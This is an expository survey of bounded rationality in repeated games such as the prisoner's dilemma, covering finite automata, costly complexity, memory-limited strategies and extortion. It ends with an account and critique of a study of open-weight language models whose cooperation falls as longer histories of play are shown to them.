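The objection is strong for large machines. If each intended move has a one in a thousand chance of coming out wrong, two players making 2,000 moves in a 1,000-round game have only a 14 percent chance of finishing without a mistake. A mistake during a check looks exactly like a forgotten sequence, and the punishment is permanent. The players could agree to overlook a few wrong moves in each check, but then a machine could store only part of the sequence and use the freed states to count.

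The objection is much weaker when the limits are small. In the 100-round game, a machine with 99 states cannot count to the end anyway, so the players don't need a complicated pattern, but they do need something more forgiving than grim trigger. Three states are enough for a machine that cooperates until the other player defects, then defects until the other player has defected twice more in a row, and then cooperates again. If Ann's machine defects by mistake in round 10, Bob's machine defects in round 11, both defect in rounds 12 and 13, and both cooperate again from round 14.

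| Both players use | States | Largest limit at which this is an equilibrium over 100 rounds | After a single mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | 2 | 49 | They take turns defecting |
| Grim trigger | 2 | 99 | Both soon defect for good |
| Two rounds of joint punishment | 3 | 99 | They cooperate again from the fourth round after it |

The three-state machine is as hard to exploit as grim trigger. A player who defects against it gains 2 points, then loses at least 2 in each of the next two rounds, if the game lasts that long. Defecting in round 100 can add 2 points, which at best makes up for an earlier defection. A player comes out ahead only by defecting in round 100 and never before, which takes 100 states. These limits assume play without mistakes. Frequent mistakes may change the best reply to each machine.

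### When one machine is much larger

In the example with 97 states, the player with the larger machine finished 5 points ahead. In *Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, Ben-Porath (1991) studied how much a player gains from having a larger machine in a zero-sum game, where whatever one player wins, the other loses.

Matching pennies is the standard example. Each player shows heads or tails. One wins a point if the coins match, and the other wins it if they differ. A player who can predict the other's next move wins every time. If both choose at random, they break even on average.

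A player with a small machine can defend against a larger one by being hard to predict. The player draws a random sequence of heads and tails, one for each of the machine's states, and the machine repeats it. The opponent can only guess during the first pass. To win after that, the opponent's machine must identify the sequence, and the number of possible sequences doubles with each state the small machine has. Ben-Porath proved that this defence works if the larger machine's size grows more slowly than an exponential function of the smaller one's. As both machines grow, the average result then approaches that of a single round between two good players, so a machine whose size is the square or cube of the other's gains no lasting advantage.

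A sufficiently large machine can identify the smaller one from its moves and then give the best reply every round. *Complexity and Effective Prediction* (Neyman and Spencer, 2008) shows that in matching pennies this takes about 2^k states, where k is the number of states in the smaller machine. The change is gradual, and a machine with around 1.999^k states already wins almost every round once k is large. Identifying the smaller machine also takes time. In the known results, even a player with no limit on size needs many more than k log k rounds to get the full benefit, and Neyman has conjectured that with far fewer rounds than that it gains nothing on average.

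In the prisoner's dilemma, predicting Ann's moves doesn't help Bob punish her more severely. His harshest punishment is to defect every round, whatever she does, and a machine with one state can do that. Ann also needs only one state to secure at least 1 point a round, so Bob cannot push her below that, however large his machine is. In other games, a player with a much larger machine can reduce the minimum that the opponent can secure, which widens the range of bargains the opponent might have to accept.

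Ben-Porath's theorem does not determine how the players divide their gains above the floor. The lopsided three-round cycle, for example, remains an equilibrium of the endless game if both machines are large enough to carry it out. The theorem also does not protect a badly chosen small machine. A one-state machine that always cooperates scores 0 points in every round against a one-state machine that always defects, which scores 5.

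### Turing machines and limits on time

A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, has a finite set of internal states and an unlimited tape on which it can write. Limiting the number of states restricts the machine's program but not its memory. *On Play by Means of Computing Machines* (Nimrod Megiddo and Avi Wigderson, 1986) examines the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma under this limit. Its results suggest that play close to full cooperation can still be an equilibrium, even though the machines can record the whole history and count the rounds.

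A machine that counts rounds also needs the number at which to stop cooperating and defect. Unless that number is supplied during play, the program must contain it. Some numbers, such as a million, have short descriptions, but most numbers of that size need about 20 binary digits, so a program that is too short cannot contain them. The program does not need to contain the number if the machine is told how long the game will last.

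Mor and Rosenschein tell the players how long the game lasts but limit their computing time. The game runs for N ticks of a clock. If a player has not chosen a move by the next tick, that player waits and neither player scores. A player using grim trigger only has to check each round whether the other player cooperated, and can do this without falling behind. A player who wants to defect only in the last round must also compare a counter with N. This takes an extra tick, and an opponent using grim trigger responds to the delay by defecting permanently. With the paper's payoffs, it is therefore an equilibrium for both players to use grim trigger.

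The result holds only if players are too slow to compare all the binary digits of N in one tick. A modern processor compares 64 digits in a single step, so if a tick is one such step, the game would have to last more than 2^64 ticks, about 18 billion billion. This equilibrium is also no safer from mistakes than those Mor and Rosenschein criticise, because it too relies on grim trigger. They suggest that players would be less vulnerable to noise if they could leave a partner and find another.

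More computing power can create equilibria as well as remove them. In *Bounded Rationality of Restricted Turing Machines*, Chen and Tang (2015) compared a tight limit on computing time with a much looser one in the infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. Some pairs of strategies are in equilibrium only under the tight limit, because the looser one lets a player find a profitable deviation. Others are in equilibrium only under the looser limit, and some of these need more computing time than the tight limit allows. Chen and Tang found the same pattern for limits on memory. Their theorems do not establish whether the equilibria gained are more cooperative than those lost.

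All the results about finite automata limit the machine that plays the game, but not the reasoning of the player who chooses it. Ben-Porath separates the complexity of a strategy from the complexity of selecting it, and assumes that a player can consider every machine within the limit. Ann can therefore know that the game ends after round 100, work out what each machine would earn, and choose grim trigger because no machine she is allowed to use would earn more.

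## Costly complexity and the difficulty of finding equilibria

A limit of 99 states doesn't lower Ann's payoff as long as she stays within it. She can keep a punishing state that she never uses, which deters Bob from defecting. If every state she kept lowered her payoff, she would have a reason to drop the unused one.

### A price on counting

Penalizing complexity and capping it have similar effects when the players know which round is the last. Ariel Rubinstein's *Modeling Bounded Rationality* (1998) compares the two in a game of up to T rounds. In each round, both players choose whether to continue or stop. If both continue, each earns 3 points. If either stops, the game ends. A player who stops alone earns 5 points and the other earns 0, but if both stop, each earns 1. A machine needs T states to count to the last round and stop there, but only one state to continue every time.

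With a cap below T states, continuing to the end is an equilibrium. With a price of c points per state, a player who stops in the last round gains 2 points but pays for T − 1 extra states, so continuing to the end is an equilibrium when

c ≥ 2/(T − 1).

In a game of 101 rounds, cooperation requires a penalty of at least 0.02 points per state. With a smaller penalty, the only equilibrium without randomisation is for both players to stop in the first round. A low penalty on computation therefore removes cooperation from this game, just as a generous cap does.

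### How grim trigger loses its threat

An infinitely repeated game has no last round to count to, and a penalty on states weakens threats instead. In *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Rubinstein (1986) deducts a small amount from a player's payoff in every round for each state in the player's machine, whether or not that state is used. He takes the limiting case, in which the penalty is too small to outweigh any difference in average payoff. A player therefore chooses the machine with the fewest states among those that earn the highest average.

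Suppose Ann and Bob both start with grim trigger.

1. They cooperate in every round and average 3 points. No machine of any size would earn either of them more.
2. Neither machine ever enters its defecting state, because neither player ever defects.
3. Ann switches to a one-state machine that always cooperates. She still averages 3 points, and she saves a state.
4. Bob now faces a machine that cannot punish him, so he switches to always defecting, which also takes one state.

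The third step already shows that mutual grim trigger is not an equilibrium. Mutual tit for tat is not one either, because its defecting state also goes unused. Rubinstein compares such states to institutions and human abilities that decay without regular use.

His solution also requires that neither player would want to change machines later in the game. Players then drop any state they need only in the opening rounds. They use every remaining state repeatedly, so any rounds they use to punish must already be part of their regular cycle.

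Such punishments cannot protect cooperation. Suppose Ann and Bob repeat a cycle of one round of mutual defection and three of mutual cooperation, which averages 2.5 points, and Bob defects in the last cooperative round. Ann's machine can respond only by skipping some of the rounds that would have come next. The next round is the mutual defection, so any stretch they skip begins with the worst round and averages at most 2.5 points. Skipping it does Bob no harm, and he keeps the 2 points he gained by defecting. Rubinstein proved that every cycle of mutual cooperation and mutual defection has a round in which a player can gain by defecting like this.

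Full cooperation therefore cannot be a solution of the infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma. The players either defect forever or take turns exploiting each other in proportions that give each player more than 1 point on average.

Turn-taking survives because the threat to punish a player who refuses to give needs no extra state. *Modeling Bounded Rationality in Economic Theory* (Rubinstein, 2021) describes two machines that take turns using only two states, Take and Give. In Take, a machine defects until the other player cooperates, then moves to Give. In Give, it cooperates once and returns to Take. If one machine starts in each state, both average 2.5 points a round. If a player refuses to give, the other machine stays in Take, so both defect and the player earns 1 point a round.

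### Cooperation after a display of punishment

Abreu and Rubinstein (1988), in *The Structure of Nash Equilibrium in Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, use a weaker solution concept. Each player chooses a machine once, before the first round, and cannot drop any of its states later, so a state that is useful only at the start can be worth having.

This allows full cooperation to return. Ann and Bob can each use the three-state machine that answers a defection with two rounds of joint punishment, but start it in the first of its punishing states. They both defect in rounds 1 and 2, then cooperate from round 3 onwards. Bob still doesn't gain by defecting later, because Ann's machine then returns to its starting state and punishes him for two rounds. He also can't switch to a machine with only two states, because it cannot defect exactly twice in a row and then cooperate for good, which is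 what it takes to bring Ann's machine into lasting cooperation. The two opening rounds don't affect the long-run average payoff, which is 3.

With these payoffs, one opening round would not be enough. A player who always defected would then alternate between earning 1 and 5, which also averages 3, and that strategy needs only one state.

Rubinstein and Abreu prove that the average payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma must lie on one of two lines. On one, the players mix mutual cooperation with mutual defection, and both earn the same amount, between 1 and 3 points. On the other, they take turns exploiting each other. They cannot combine the two. Suppose they repeat a cycle in which both cooperate for two rounds and then Ann alone defects. Bob cooperates in all three rounds, so his only use for three states is to check that Ann defects on schedule. One cooperating state would earn him the same,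 so he stops counting, and Ann can then defect whenever she likes. In *Complexity Considerations*, Rubinstein compares this to two paratroopers who must jump one after the other, the first at the count of 100 and the second at 101. The second can avoid counting by watching the first, but then cannot tell whether the first jumped on time.

More memory for one player would not change these equilibria. The best reply to a machine with m states never needs more than m states, so both players use machines of the same size.

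Reducing the penalty for memory would not gradually restore the missing bargains either. With no penalty for extra states, the folk theorem applies in full. With any penalty, however small, only the two lines remain, which Rubinstein and Abreu call a "striking discontinuity". But this depends on players acting to avoid even the smallest penalty. Players who overlooked tiny penalties, as Radner's firms overlook tiny gains, would keep grim trigger once the penalty per state was small enough.

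Players with more foresight might also keep cooperating. In *Bounded Rationality, Strategy Simplification, and Equilibrium* (Chen, 2010), a player simplifies a machine only if the other player would still have no reason to deviate afterwards. Ann can see that Bob would exploit a machine that cannot punish him, so she keeps the unused punishment state, and mutual grim trigger survives.

Penalising monitoring undermines cooperation more than penalising states. In a variant by Banks and Sundaram, which Rubinstein's book sets as an exercise, players first minimise the number of states in their machines, then the number of transitions between them. The cooperating state of the three-state machine has one transition for when the other player cooperates and another for when the other player defects. In equilibrium the machine never uses the second, so the player removes it. The machine then cooperates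 forever, whatever the other player does. Under this penalty, the only remaining equilibria are those of the single round, which in the prisoner's dilemma means permanent defection.

### Paying for memory and choosing at random

Hernández and Solan (2014), in *Bounded Computational Capacity Equilibrium*, trace the result of Rubinstein and Abreu to two assumptions. The first is that players care about memory only as a tie-breaker, so they would accept a vastly larger machine for a tiny gain in average payoff. The second is that players choose their machines without randomising.

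Hernández and Solan change both assumptions. They subtract c points from a player's average payoff for each state in that player's machine, and they let players draw their machines at random. This restores the folk theorem for two players. As c approaches zero, the players can come close to any feasible payoffs that give each of them more than 1 point, and the total deducted for memory also approaches zero.

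| Long-run play | Average payoffs | States free | Rubinstein | Rubinstein and Abreu | Hernández and Solan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent defection | 1 and 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Equal turn-taking | 2.5 and 2.5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Full cooperation | 3 and 3 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Lopsided three-round cycle | 3.67 and 2 | Yes | No | No | Yes |

Their equilibrium begins with k³ rounds of mutual defection, for a large whole number k. The players then alternate blocks of cooperation and defection in a long "babbling" phase, before repeating the cycle that produces the agreed payoffs. To play this cycle, the machines reuse states from the babbling phase. A few of these states accept either move from the other player, so a defection there goes unpunished.

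Each player draws the positions of these weak points at random, so an opponent must search for them to exploit them. Each wrong guess brings another k³ rounds of punishment, and a machine needs about k³ states to get through those rounds. A successful search would therefore take a machine with on the order of k⁴ states, compared with about k³ for the equilibrium machines.

The price of memory must be high enough to make the search unprofitable, but low enough for the players to want the equilibrium machines. Hernández and Solan use a temptation payoff of 4, and their proof works when

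12/k⁴ < c < η/(4k³),

where η is slightly less than either player's gain over mutual defection. If η is 1 and k is 100, the machines have about 1.02 million states, and each state must cost between 0.12 and 0.25 millionths of a point. As memory gets cheaper, the players need a larger k and therefore larger machines. Hernández and Solan themselves call the machines in their proof "outrageously large".

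A small but positive penalty for memory thus makes more bargains possible, including unequal ones. If memory again mattered only for breaking ties between equal payoffs, a player would build whatever machine it needed to find the weak points, and this construction would fail. Hernández and Solan do not know which payoffs would be possible in that case for players who randomise.

They also let players draw a machine at random without lowering their payoffs. Halpern and Pass found in *Game Theory with Costly Computation* that a game may have no equilibrium when computation lowers payoffs. Rock-paper-scissors shows how this could happen if randomising lowers a player's payoff. Against an opponent who picks all three options equally often, every option does equally well, so a player would do better by always playing rock than by randomising. The opponent would then switch to paper, and no pair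 of choices would be stable.

### Finding an equilibrium with three or more players

In all these models, players find the best machine without effort. With two players, this is only a mild idealisation. The worst punishment a player can face is the solution of a zero-sum game, which standard methods can compute quickly. This punishment is the threat the folk theorem needs. Michael Littman and Peter Stone used it to build an algorithm that finds an equilibrium in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the game.

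With three or more players, even the harshest punishment can be hard to compute. Borgs, Chayes and colleagues prove this in *The Myth of the Folk Theorem* (2007) with a game about colouring a network with three colours so that no two linked points match. Two players each name a point and a colour for it. The third wins if their answers are inconsistent or if it guesses a point that one of them named. How low the two can keep the third player's winnings depends on whether a valid colouring exists. Deciding that is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it in polynomial time for every network.

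Players might still find an equilibrium without knowing the worst punishment. Borgs and colleagues rule out a general shortcut by adding a third player, the "kibitzer", to an arbitrary two-player game. As the other two move, the kibitzer picks one of them and suggests a different move for that player. If the suggested move would have earned the player more in the original game, the player pays the kibitzer the difference, and if it would have earned less, the kibitzer pays the player the difference.

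All three players can guarantee themselves an average payoff of at least 0. The two original players can do this by playing best replies to each other, and the kibitzer can do it by drawing suggestions for one player with the same probabilities that player uses. Since the payoffs always sum to zero, everyone averages exactly 0 in every equilibrium, and no threat can push anyone lower. The original players must play an equilibrium of their own single-round game in every round, because otherwise the kibitzer could gain by suggesting a better move.

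An algorithm that solved every repeated three-player game would thus also solve every two-player game played once. The two-player problem is complete for a class called PPAD, and computer scientists presume no polynomial-time algorithm exists for it. The difficulty remains even if players accept a close approximation and all payoffs are −1, 0 or 1. It also means that, with three or more players, no fast, general-purpose learning method can be an equilibrium in every game, because in some games a player would gain by switching methods while the others did not.

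Faster computers would help only a little with the hardest cases. If each additional move doubled the work, a computer a thousand times faster could handle only about ten more moves. But these are worst cases, and many games are easy. In a three-player version of the prisoner's dilemma, the other two players can punish a player most severely by defecting. Borgs and colleagues also show how to approximate the worst punishment efficiently when players have a small, fixed set of moves and care only about how many others choose each one. Their theorem is therefore no reason to expect groups to fail to find cooperation in ordinary social dilemmas.

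### Punishing in secret

Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2013), in *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem*, argue that the hardness result gives deviators too much computing power and the other players too little memory. Borgs and colleagues count any profitable deviation, even one nobody could compute in reasonable time, and their players cannot store the results of earlier calculations. Halpern and colleagues show that if all players are limited to polynomial time and can store earlier results, and if secure public-key encryption exists, an algorithm can find an approximate equilibrium in polynomial time.

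The players start by repeating an agreed sequence of moves. If one of them deviates, each of the others creates a pair of encryption keys and announces the public key through moves in the game, with some moves standing for 0 and others for 1. One of these punishers then chooses a random number and sends it to the others in encrypted form. They all use this number to compute the same stream of apparently random choices, which they use to coordinate their punishment for the rest of the game.

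A shared secret makes harsher punishments possible. Suppose the original two-player game gives each player 1 point when both choose the same side of a coin. If the two share a secret random list, they match every time, but the kibitzer's suggestions match only half the time, so the kibitzer loses half a point a round on average. It could always secure 0 if the players randomised separately. Joint punishments are also easier to compute, because standard methods can find the best one directly.

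Punishing forever may hurt the punishers too, so they might not carry out the threat. Halpern and colleagues therefore also construct an equilibrium with shorter punishments, which the punishers are willing to carry out. In this version, the punishers replace their keys regularly, so a deviator who happens to know one key gains little from it.

This arrangement still works if everyone has more computing power, because the players can use longer keys, which add a little to the work of encrypting a message and far more to the work of breaking the code. But the threat of punishment no longer deters a player who can use much greater computing power or a better method to break the encryption, if the others cannot prevent it. That player could deviate, predict the punishers' moves and choose the best reply to each one.

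## Memory of past play

Every threat that sustains cooperation relies on a record of what the other player did. A player who remembers nothing can only always cooperate, never cooperate, or cooperate with a fixed probability. The best reply to each of these is to defect in every round, so a repeated prisoner's dilemma without memory ends the same way as a single round.

People also cooperate less without a record of earlier rounds. In the experiment in *Limited memory optimizes cooperation in social dilemma experiments* (2021), about half of all moves were cooperative near the start. Cooperation then fell to about 10 percent in the session without memory, but ended above 50 percent in all four sessions with memory.

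Agents can sustain cooperation while remembering only the previous round. A memory-one strategy consists of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome of that round: both players cooperated, only this player did, only the other did, or neither did. In that order, tit for tat is 1, 0, 1, 0, and grim trigger is 1, 0, 0, 0.

### Why a longer memory may earn nothing extra

In *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, Press and Dyson (2012) proved that if the same game repeats indefinitely, a player gains nothing by remembering more rounds than the opponent does. For example, if Ann's move depends only on the previous round, Bob gains nothing by basing his on the last thousand.

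1. Take all the rounds that follow mutual cooperation. Bob cooperates in some of them and defects in others, depending on older events. Say he cooperates in 80 percent.
2. Ann doesn't remember those older events, so they cannot affect her move.
3. Replace Bob with a player who cooperates with probability 0.8 after mutual cooperation, and do the same for the other three outcomes. In the long run, each outcome then occurs exactly as often as before.
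4. Average scores depend only on how often each outcome occurs, so neither player's score changes.

Bob therefore earns no more with his thousand rounds of memory than he could with some memory-one strategy. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2017) extended this idea in *K-Memory Strategies in Repeated Games*, showing that against any strategy that uses the last k rounds of an infinitely repeated game, some best reply also uses only the last k rounds, although k − 1 may be too few.

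They also showed that this fails when the game has a fixed length, because a player who sees only the few most recent rounds cannot count up to the final one.

Press and Dyson's proof concerns what Bob can earn when Ann keeps to a short-memory strategy. If Ann also remembered more, the two might be able to sustain cooperation that isn't possible with one round of memory.

### Extortion with one round of memory

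A memory-one player can even force an unequal division on an opponent with a far longer memory. Suppose Ann wants to gain three points for every point that Bob earns above the 1 per round of mutual defection. Press and Dyson give a strategy that does this with the payoffs used here:

| Previous round | Ann's points above 1 | Bob's points above 1 | Ann's minus three times Bob's | Ann's chance of cooperating next |
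|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 2 | 2 | −4 | 11/13 |
| Only Ann cooperated | −1 | 4 | −13 | 1/2 |
| Only Bob cooperated | 4 | −1 | 7 | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Press and Dyson use determinants to prove that it works, but there is a shorter argument. To set her probability of cooperating next, Ann takes her last move, counting cooperation as 1 and defection as 0, and adds 1/26 of the number in the fourth column. After mutual cooperation, for example, this gives 1 − 4/26 = 11/13. Over a long game her rate of cooperation cannot keep rising or keep falling, so these adjustments must average zero. The fourth column must then average zero too, which makes Ann's average gain above 1 exactly three times Bob's, however Bob plays.

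Bob can only choose how much there is to divide. If he always defects, they each average 1 point a round. If he tosses a coin each round, he averages 1.52 and Ann 2.56. His best reply is to cooperate every time, which earns him 1.91 and Ann 3.73. Ann then cooperates in only 7 of every 11 rounds, and together they average 5.64 points a round instead of the 6 they would get if both always cooperated.

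Press and Dyson simulated a game in which Bob keeps making small changes that raise his own score, while Ann demands five times his gain. In every run, Bob ended up giving Ann the most she could get. If Bob understands what Ann is doing, his only other option is to refuse to cooperate until she lowers her demand. Refusing hurts both of them, and it works only if Ann is watching and can change her strategy. It also requires insight into Ann, which a longer memory would not replace.

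Extortion works badly between equals. If Ann and Bob both demand three times the other's gain, both demands can be met only if both gains are zero. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012) points out that an extortion strategy that spreads through a population meets more copies of itself, and so undermines its own success. It does better when members of one population play against members of another. It can also be stable if extortioners recognise each other, according to *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012).

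More generous strategies from the same mathematical family forgive some defections and do better within a single population. *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013) reports that in all but the smallest populations, these strategies resist replacement by other strategies and can displace the uncooperative members of the family.

### When longer memory favours cooperation

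Tit for tat and grim trigger both handle mistakes badly. Win-stay, lose-shift is a better memory-one strategy. It cooperates if both players made the same move in the previous round and defects otherwise. If both players use it and one defects by mistake, both defect in the next round and then cooperate again.

With the payoffs used here, however, one round of punishment is too weak to deter defection, because a player who always defects against win-stay, lose-shift earns as much on average as one who cooperates.

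*Memory-n strategies of direct reciprocity* (Hilbe, Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues, 2017) examines strategies that punish for longer. An "all-or-none" player with a memory of k rounds cooperates only if the two players' moves matched in all of those rounds. After a defection, two such players both defect for k rounds and then cooperate again.

Hilbe and colleagues use a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating costs a player c and gives the other a benefit b. Defecting once saves c, but costs b − c in each of the next k rounds. It does not pay if

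k(b − c) ≥ c, or b/c ≥ (k + 1)/k.

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a defector gains 2 at first, then loses 2 in each punishment round that is played. If δ is the probability that the game continues after each round and punishment lasts up to k rounds, defecting brings no expected net gain when δ + δ² + … + δᵏ is at least 1. The table gives both thresholds, assuming no mistakes. Its last column shows how often two all-or-none players cooperate if each move has a 1 percent chance of coming out wrong.

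| Rounds remembered | Benefit-to-cost ratio needed | Continuation probability needed | Cooperation with 1 percent mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 97% |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.62 | 95% |
| 3 | 1.33 | 0.54 | 93% |
| 10 | 1.1 | 0.50 | 81% |
| 80 | 1.01 | 0.50 | 21% |

Remembering two rounds of past play makes cooperation possible in many games where remembering one is not enough. Each further round of memory adds less to the deterrent against defection, while each mistake does more harm.

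Hilbe and colleagues checked all 65,536 memory-two strategies that do not randomise, assuming that players made mistakes in 1 percent of moves. For typical benefits and costs of cooperation, they found eleven cooperative equilibria, all of which behaved like all-or-none strategies or delayed versions of them. Another fifteen equilibria led to mutual defection, so a longer memory did not guarantee cooperation.

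In simulated populations where players imitate successful strategies, cooperation rose sharply once the benefit exceeded 1.5 times the cost if players remembered two rounds, but became substantial only above twice the cost if they remembered one. The extra memory did little when players remembered how often each had cooperated but not in which round. Remembering the timing seems to matter because it lets two similar players start cooperating again in the same round.

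Stewart and Plotkin (2016), in *Small groups and long memories promote cooperation*, found that as memory grew, strategies that could sustain cooperation against every possible invader became more numerous relative to equally resistant defecting strategies. A player with a long memory can identify and effectively punish a rare defector among cooperators, but punishing a rare cooperator among defectors changes little because everybody defects anyway.

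Memory also evolved in their simulations, which began with ten players who remembered one round and set the benefit of cooperating at only 1.2 times its cost. Memories lengthened and cooperators displaced the defectors when the players met in pairs. When all ten played in one group, however, memory reached only two rounds in 50,000 generations and defectors stayed ahead. In pairs, an intermediate length of memory evolved even when remembering was costly.

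These results are compatible with Press and Dyson's proof. A long memory gives an invader no advantage against a strategy that can resist all invaders, but it helps invaders displace the many strategies that cannot. However, Stewart and Plotkin's players remember only totals, and that kind of memory helped little in Hilbe and colleagues' simulations. The two studies used different populations and payoffs, which may explain the disagreement.

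In *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms*, Knight, Harper and colleagues (2018) tested 164 strategies in simulated populations. Strategies with long memories outperformed many that do well in two-player matches. Some of the strategies the researchers trained developed a "handshake", a pattern of moves by which copies recognise each other, and used it to resist invaders.

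*Direct reciprocity between individuals that use different strategy spaces* (Schmid, Hilbe and colleagues, 2022) models repeated games between players with different memory capacities. Players who could use more complex strategies often did worse than players limited to simpler ones, yet the group did best when everyone used the complex ones. Choosing how much to remember was therefore itself a social dilemma.

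### Mistakes and grudges

An all-or-none player with 80 rounds of memory responds to one slip with 80 rounds of defection. If 1 percent of moves go wrong, there is an 80 percent chance that another slip will make the two players' moves differ before those rounds are over, which restarts the count. This is why the pair in the table cooperates only 21 percent of the time.

A player can remember 80 rounds without holding such grudges. In *Conditional cooperation with longer memory*, Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues (2024) worked out how forgiving a player can be while still deterring defection. They studied strategies that never defect first and respond only to the other player's last n moves. If such a strategy considers only how many of those moves were defections, each defection must lower its chance of cooperating by c/(nb), where c is what a player gives up by cooperating and b is what the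 other player gains.

If the benefit of receiving cooperation is twice the cost of giving it, a player who remembers one round can forgive a defection half the time. A player who remembers 80 rounds needs to lower their chance of cooperating by only 1/160 for each defection they remember. Over those 80 rounds, the defector loses half of one benefit on average, which equals the cost they avoided by defecting.

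If 1 percent of moves go wrong, two players using this rule still cooperate about 98 percent of the time, whether they remember one round or 80. Long memory therefore leads to grudges only when players follow a rule that reacts strongly to every defection they remember.

Glynatsi and colleagues found in evolutionary simulations that longer memory tends to promote cooperation, especially when players consider the exact sequence of moves. People seem to draw on more than the last round mainly in games with mistakes, where a longer record can help them distinguish accidental moves from habitual ones.

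### Language models with up to 80 rounds of history

Nobody specifies how a language model should react to past moves, so researchers have to find out by experiment how it does. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested seven open-weight models, which anyone can download. Copies of the same model played each other for up to 500 rounds. The researchers explained the payoffs in the prompt, told the model to maximise its long-run total, and gave a 99 percent chance of another round. They also included the moves and payoffs from up to 80 of the latest rounds. The model reasoned briefly before choosing a move.

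Liu and colleagues used four games and ran each combination of model, game and history length three times.

- The prisoner's dilemma paid 300, 200, 100 or 0 points.
- In the public goods game, three players each kept a point or put it into a pool, which grew by half before all three shared it equally.
- In the traveler's dilemma, two players each claimed 2, 3, 4 or 5 points. Both received the lower claim, but if the claims differed, the lower claimant gained 2 points and the higher claimant lost 2. Only a claim of 5 counted as cooperation.
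- In the trust game, mutual cooperation paid each player 10 and mutual defection 4. As the paper describes the payoffs, one player could get 20 by defecting on a cooperator, while the other would get only 6.

Grim trigger can support full cooperation in all four games if the continuation probability is at least 63 percent, so 99 percent is more than enough. The table shows cooperation rates, in percent, with 2 and with 80 rounds of visible history. In most model names, the number is the model's size in billions of parameters.

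| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 → 85 | 75 → 50 | 25 → 17 | 38 → 35 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 100 → 100 | 74 → 53 | 70 → 35 | 51 → 10 |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 100 → 100 | 83 → 46 | 99 → 100 | 45 → 2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 92 → 21 | 44 → 5 | 42 → 3 | 29 → 3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 100 → 100 | 99 → 98 | 89 → 8 | 98 → 98 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 51 → 7 |
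| GPT-OSS-120B | 100 → 100 | 75 → 4 | 93 → 13 | 93 → 7 |

Liu and colleagues classify 18 of 28 model-game pairs as "cursed", meaning that cooperation falls as the history gets longer. Every model has at least one such game. Across all pairs, cooperation averaged 23 percent with no history, 77 percent with two rounds and 50 percent with 80. Some memory was therefore essential, as theory predicts, but the longest history undid about half the gain from two rounds.

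Much of the drop in cooperation came well before the history reached 80 rounds. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92.1 percent of the time with two rounds of history, 36.2 percent with five, 23.4 percent with ten and 20.6 percent with 80. In the trust game, GPT-OSS-120B still cooperated 98.7 percent of the time with five rounds, but only 14.8 percent with 20. Tewolde and colleagues tested their models with a prompt that listed three rounds, a length at which most of these seven models cooperate well.

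The paper's text sometimes contradicts its tables. The text includes Mistral-7B among the models that cooperate consistently in the prisoner's dilemma, but the tables list it as cursed in that game. According to the text, the ten "immune" pairs stayed at or above 95 percent at every history length, but nearly all fell below that with no history. Qwen2.5-Coder also dropped to 90.2 percent in the trust game with ten rounds of history, and Llama-4-Scout dropped to 0.4 percent in the traveler's dilemma with one round.

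Llama-4-Scout still earned 4 points a round in that case, apparently because both copies claimed 4 instead of 5. The strict definition of cooperation also makes Qwen2.5-Coder's fall in the traveler's dilemma, from 89 to 8 percent, look worse than it was. Its average payoff fell only from 4.85 to 3.97, while mutual defection would have earned it 2. With three runs per setting, some averages are very uncertain. For instance, Llama-4-Scout's 46 percent in the public goods game has a standard deviation of 24 points.

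### Why longer histories reduced cooperation

Liu and colleagues suggest that an occasional defection provokes retaliation, and that both then stay in the prompt for many rounds. The written reasoning they quote fits this account. With two rounds of history, Gemma-3-12B chose to cooperate after a defection to break the pattern. With 80 rounds, it noted a long run of defections and chose to keep defecting.

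To test whether the content of the history or its length was to blame, they kept 80 rounds in the trust game's prompt but replaced the oldest 78 with invented rounds of mutual cooperation.

| Model | 80 real rounds | 78 invented rounds, 2 real | 2 real rounds only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 35% | 45% | 38% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 10% | 84% | 51% |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 2% | 88% | 45% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3% | 36% | 29% |
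| Llama-3.3-70B | 7% | 97% | 51% |

All five models cooperated more with the invented record than with the real one, so a long prompt does not by itself prevent cooperation. They also cooperated more with the invented record than with only two real rounds, which suggests that a long record of good behaviour builds trust. When 40 of the 80 rounds were real, no model cooperated more than 32 percent of the time.

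The models' reaction to a bad record may be reasonable, since a partner who has defected for 80 rounds will probably defect again, which makes cooperating look pointless. But here the partner is a copy that reads the same record in the same way. Each copy's caution gives the other more reason to be cautious, so both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

When one copy of a model saw two rounds of past play and the other saw 80, the copy with the shorter history cooperated more. In the trust game, the gap ranged from 10 percentage points for Mistral-7B to 28 for Llama-4-Scout. Player 1 always had the short history, and the two roles have different payoffs, so the roles may explain part of the gap. In the public goods game, where all players have the same role, a single GPT-OSS-20B copy with a short history cooperated 38 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent for its two partners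 with long histories.

Liu and colleagues describe distrust as contagious in groups that mix players with short and long histories, but their figures support this only for some models. Replacing one short-history player with a long-history one lowered overall cooperation from 47 to 28 percent for GPT-OSS-20B and from 76 to 62 percent for Mistral-7B. The same change raised cooperation from 83 to 89 percent for Llama-4-Scout, and it reached 90 percent with two long-history players.

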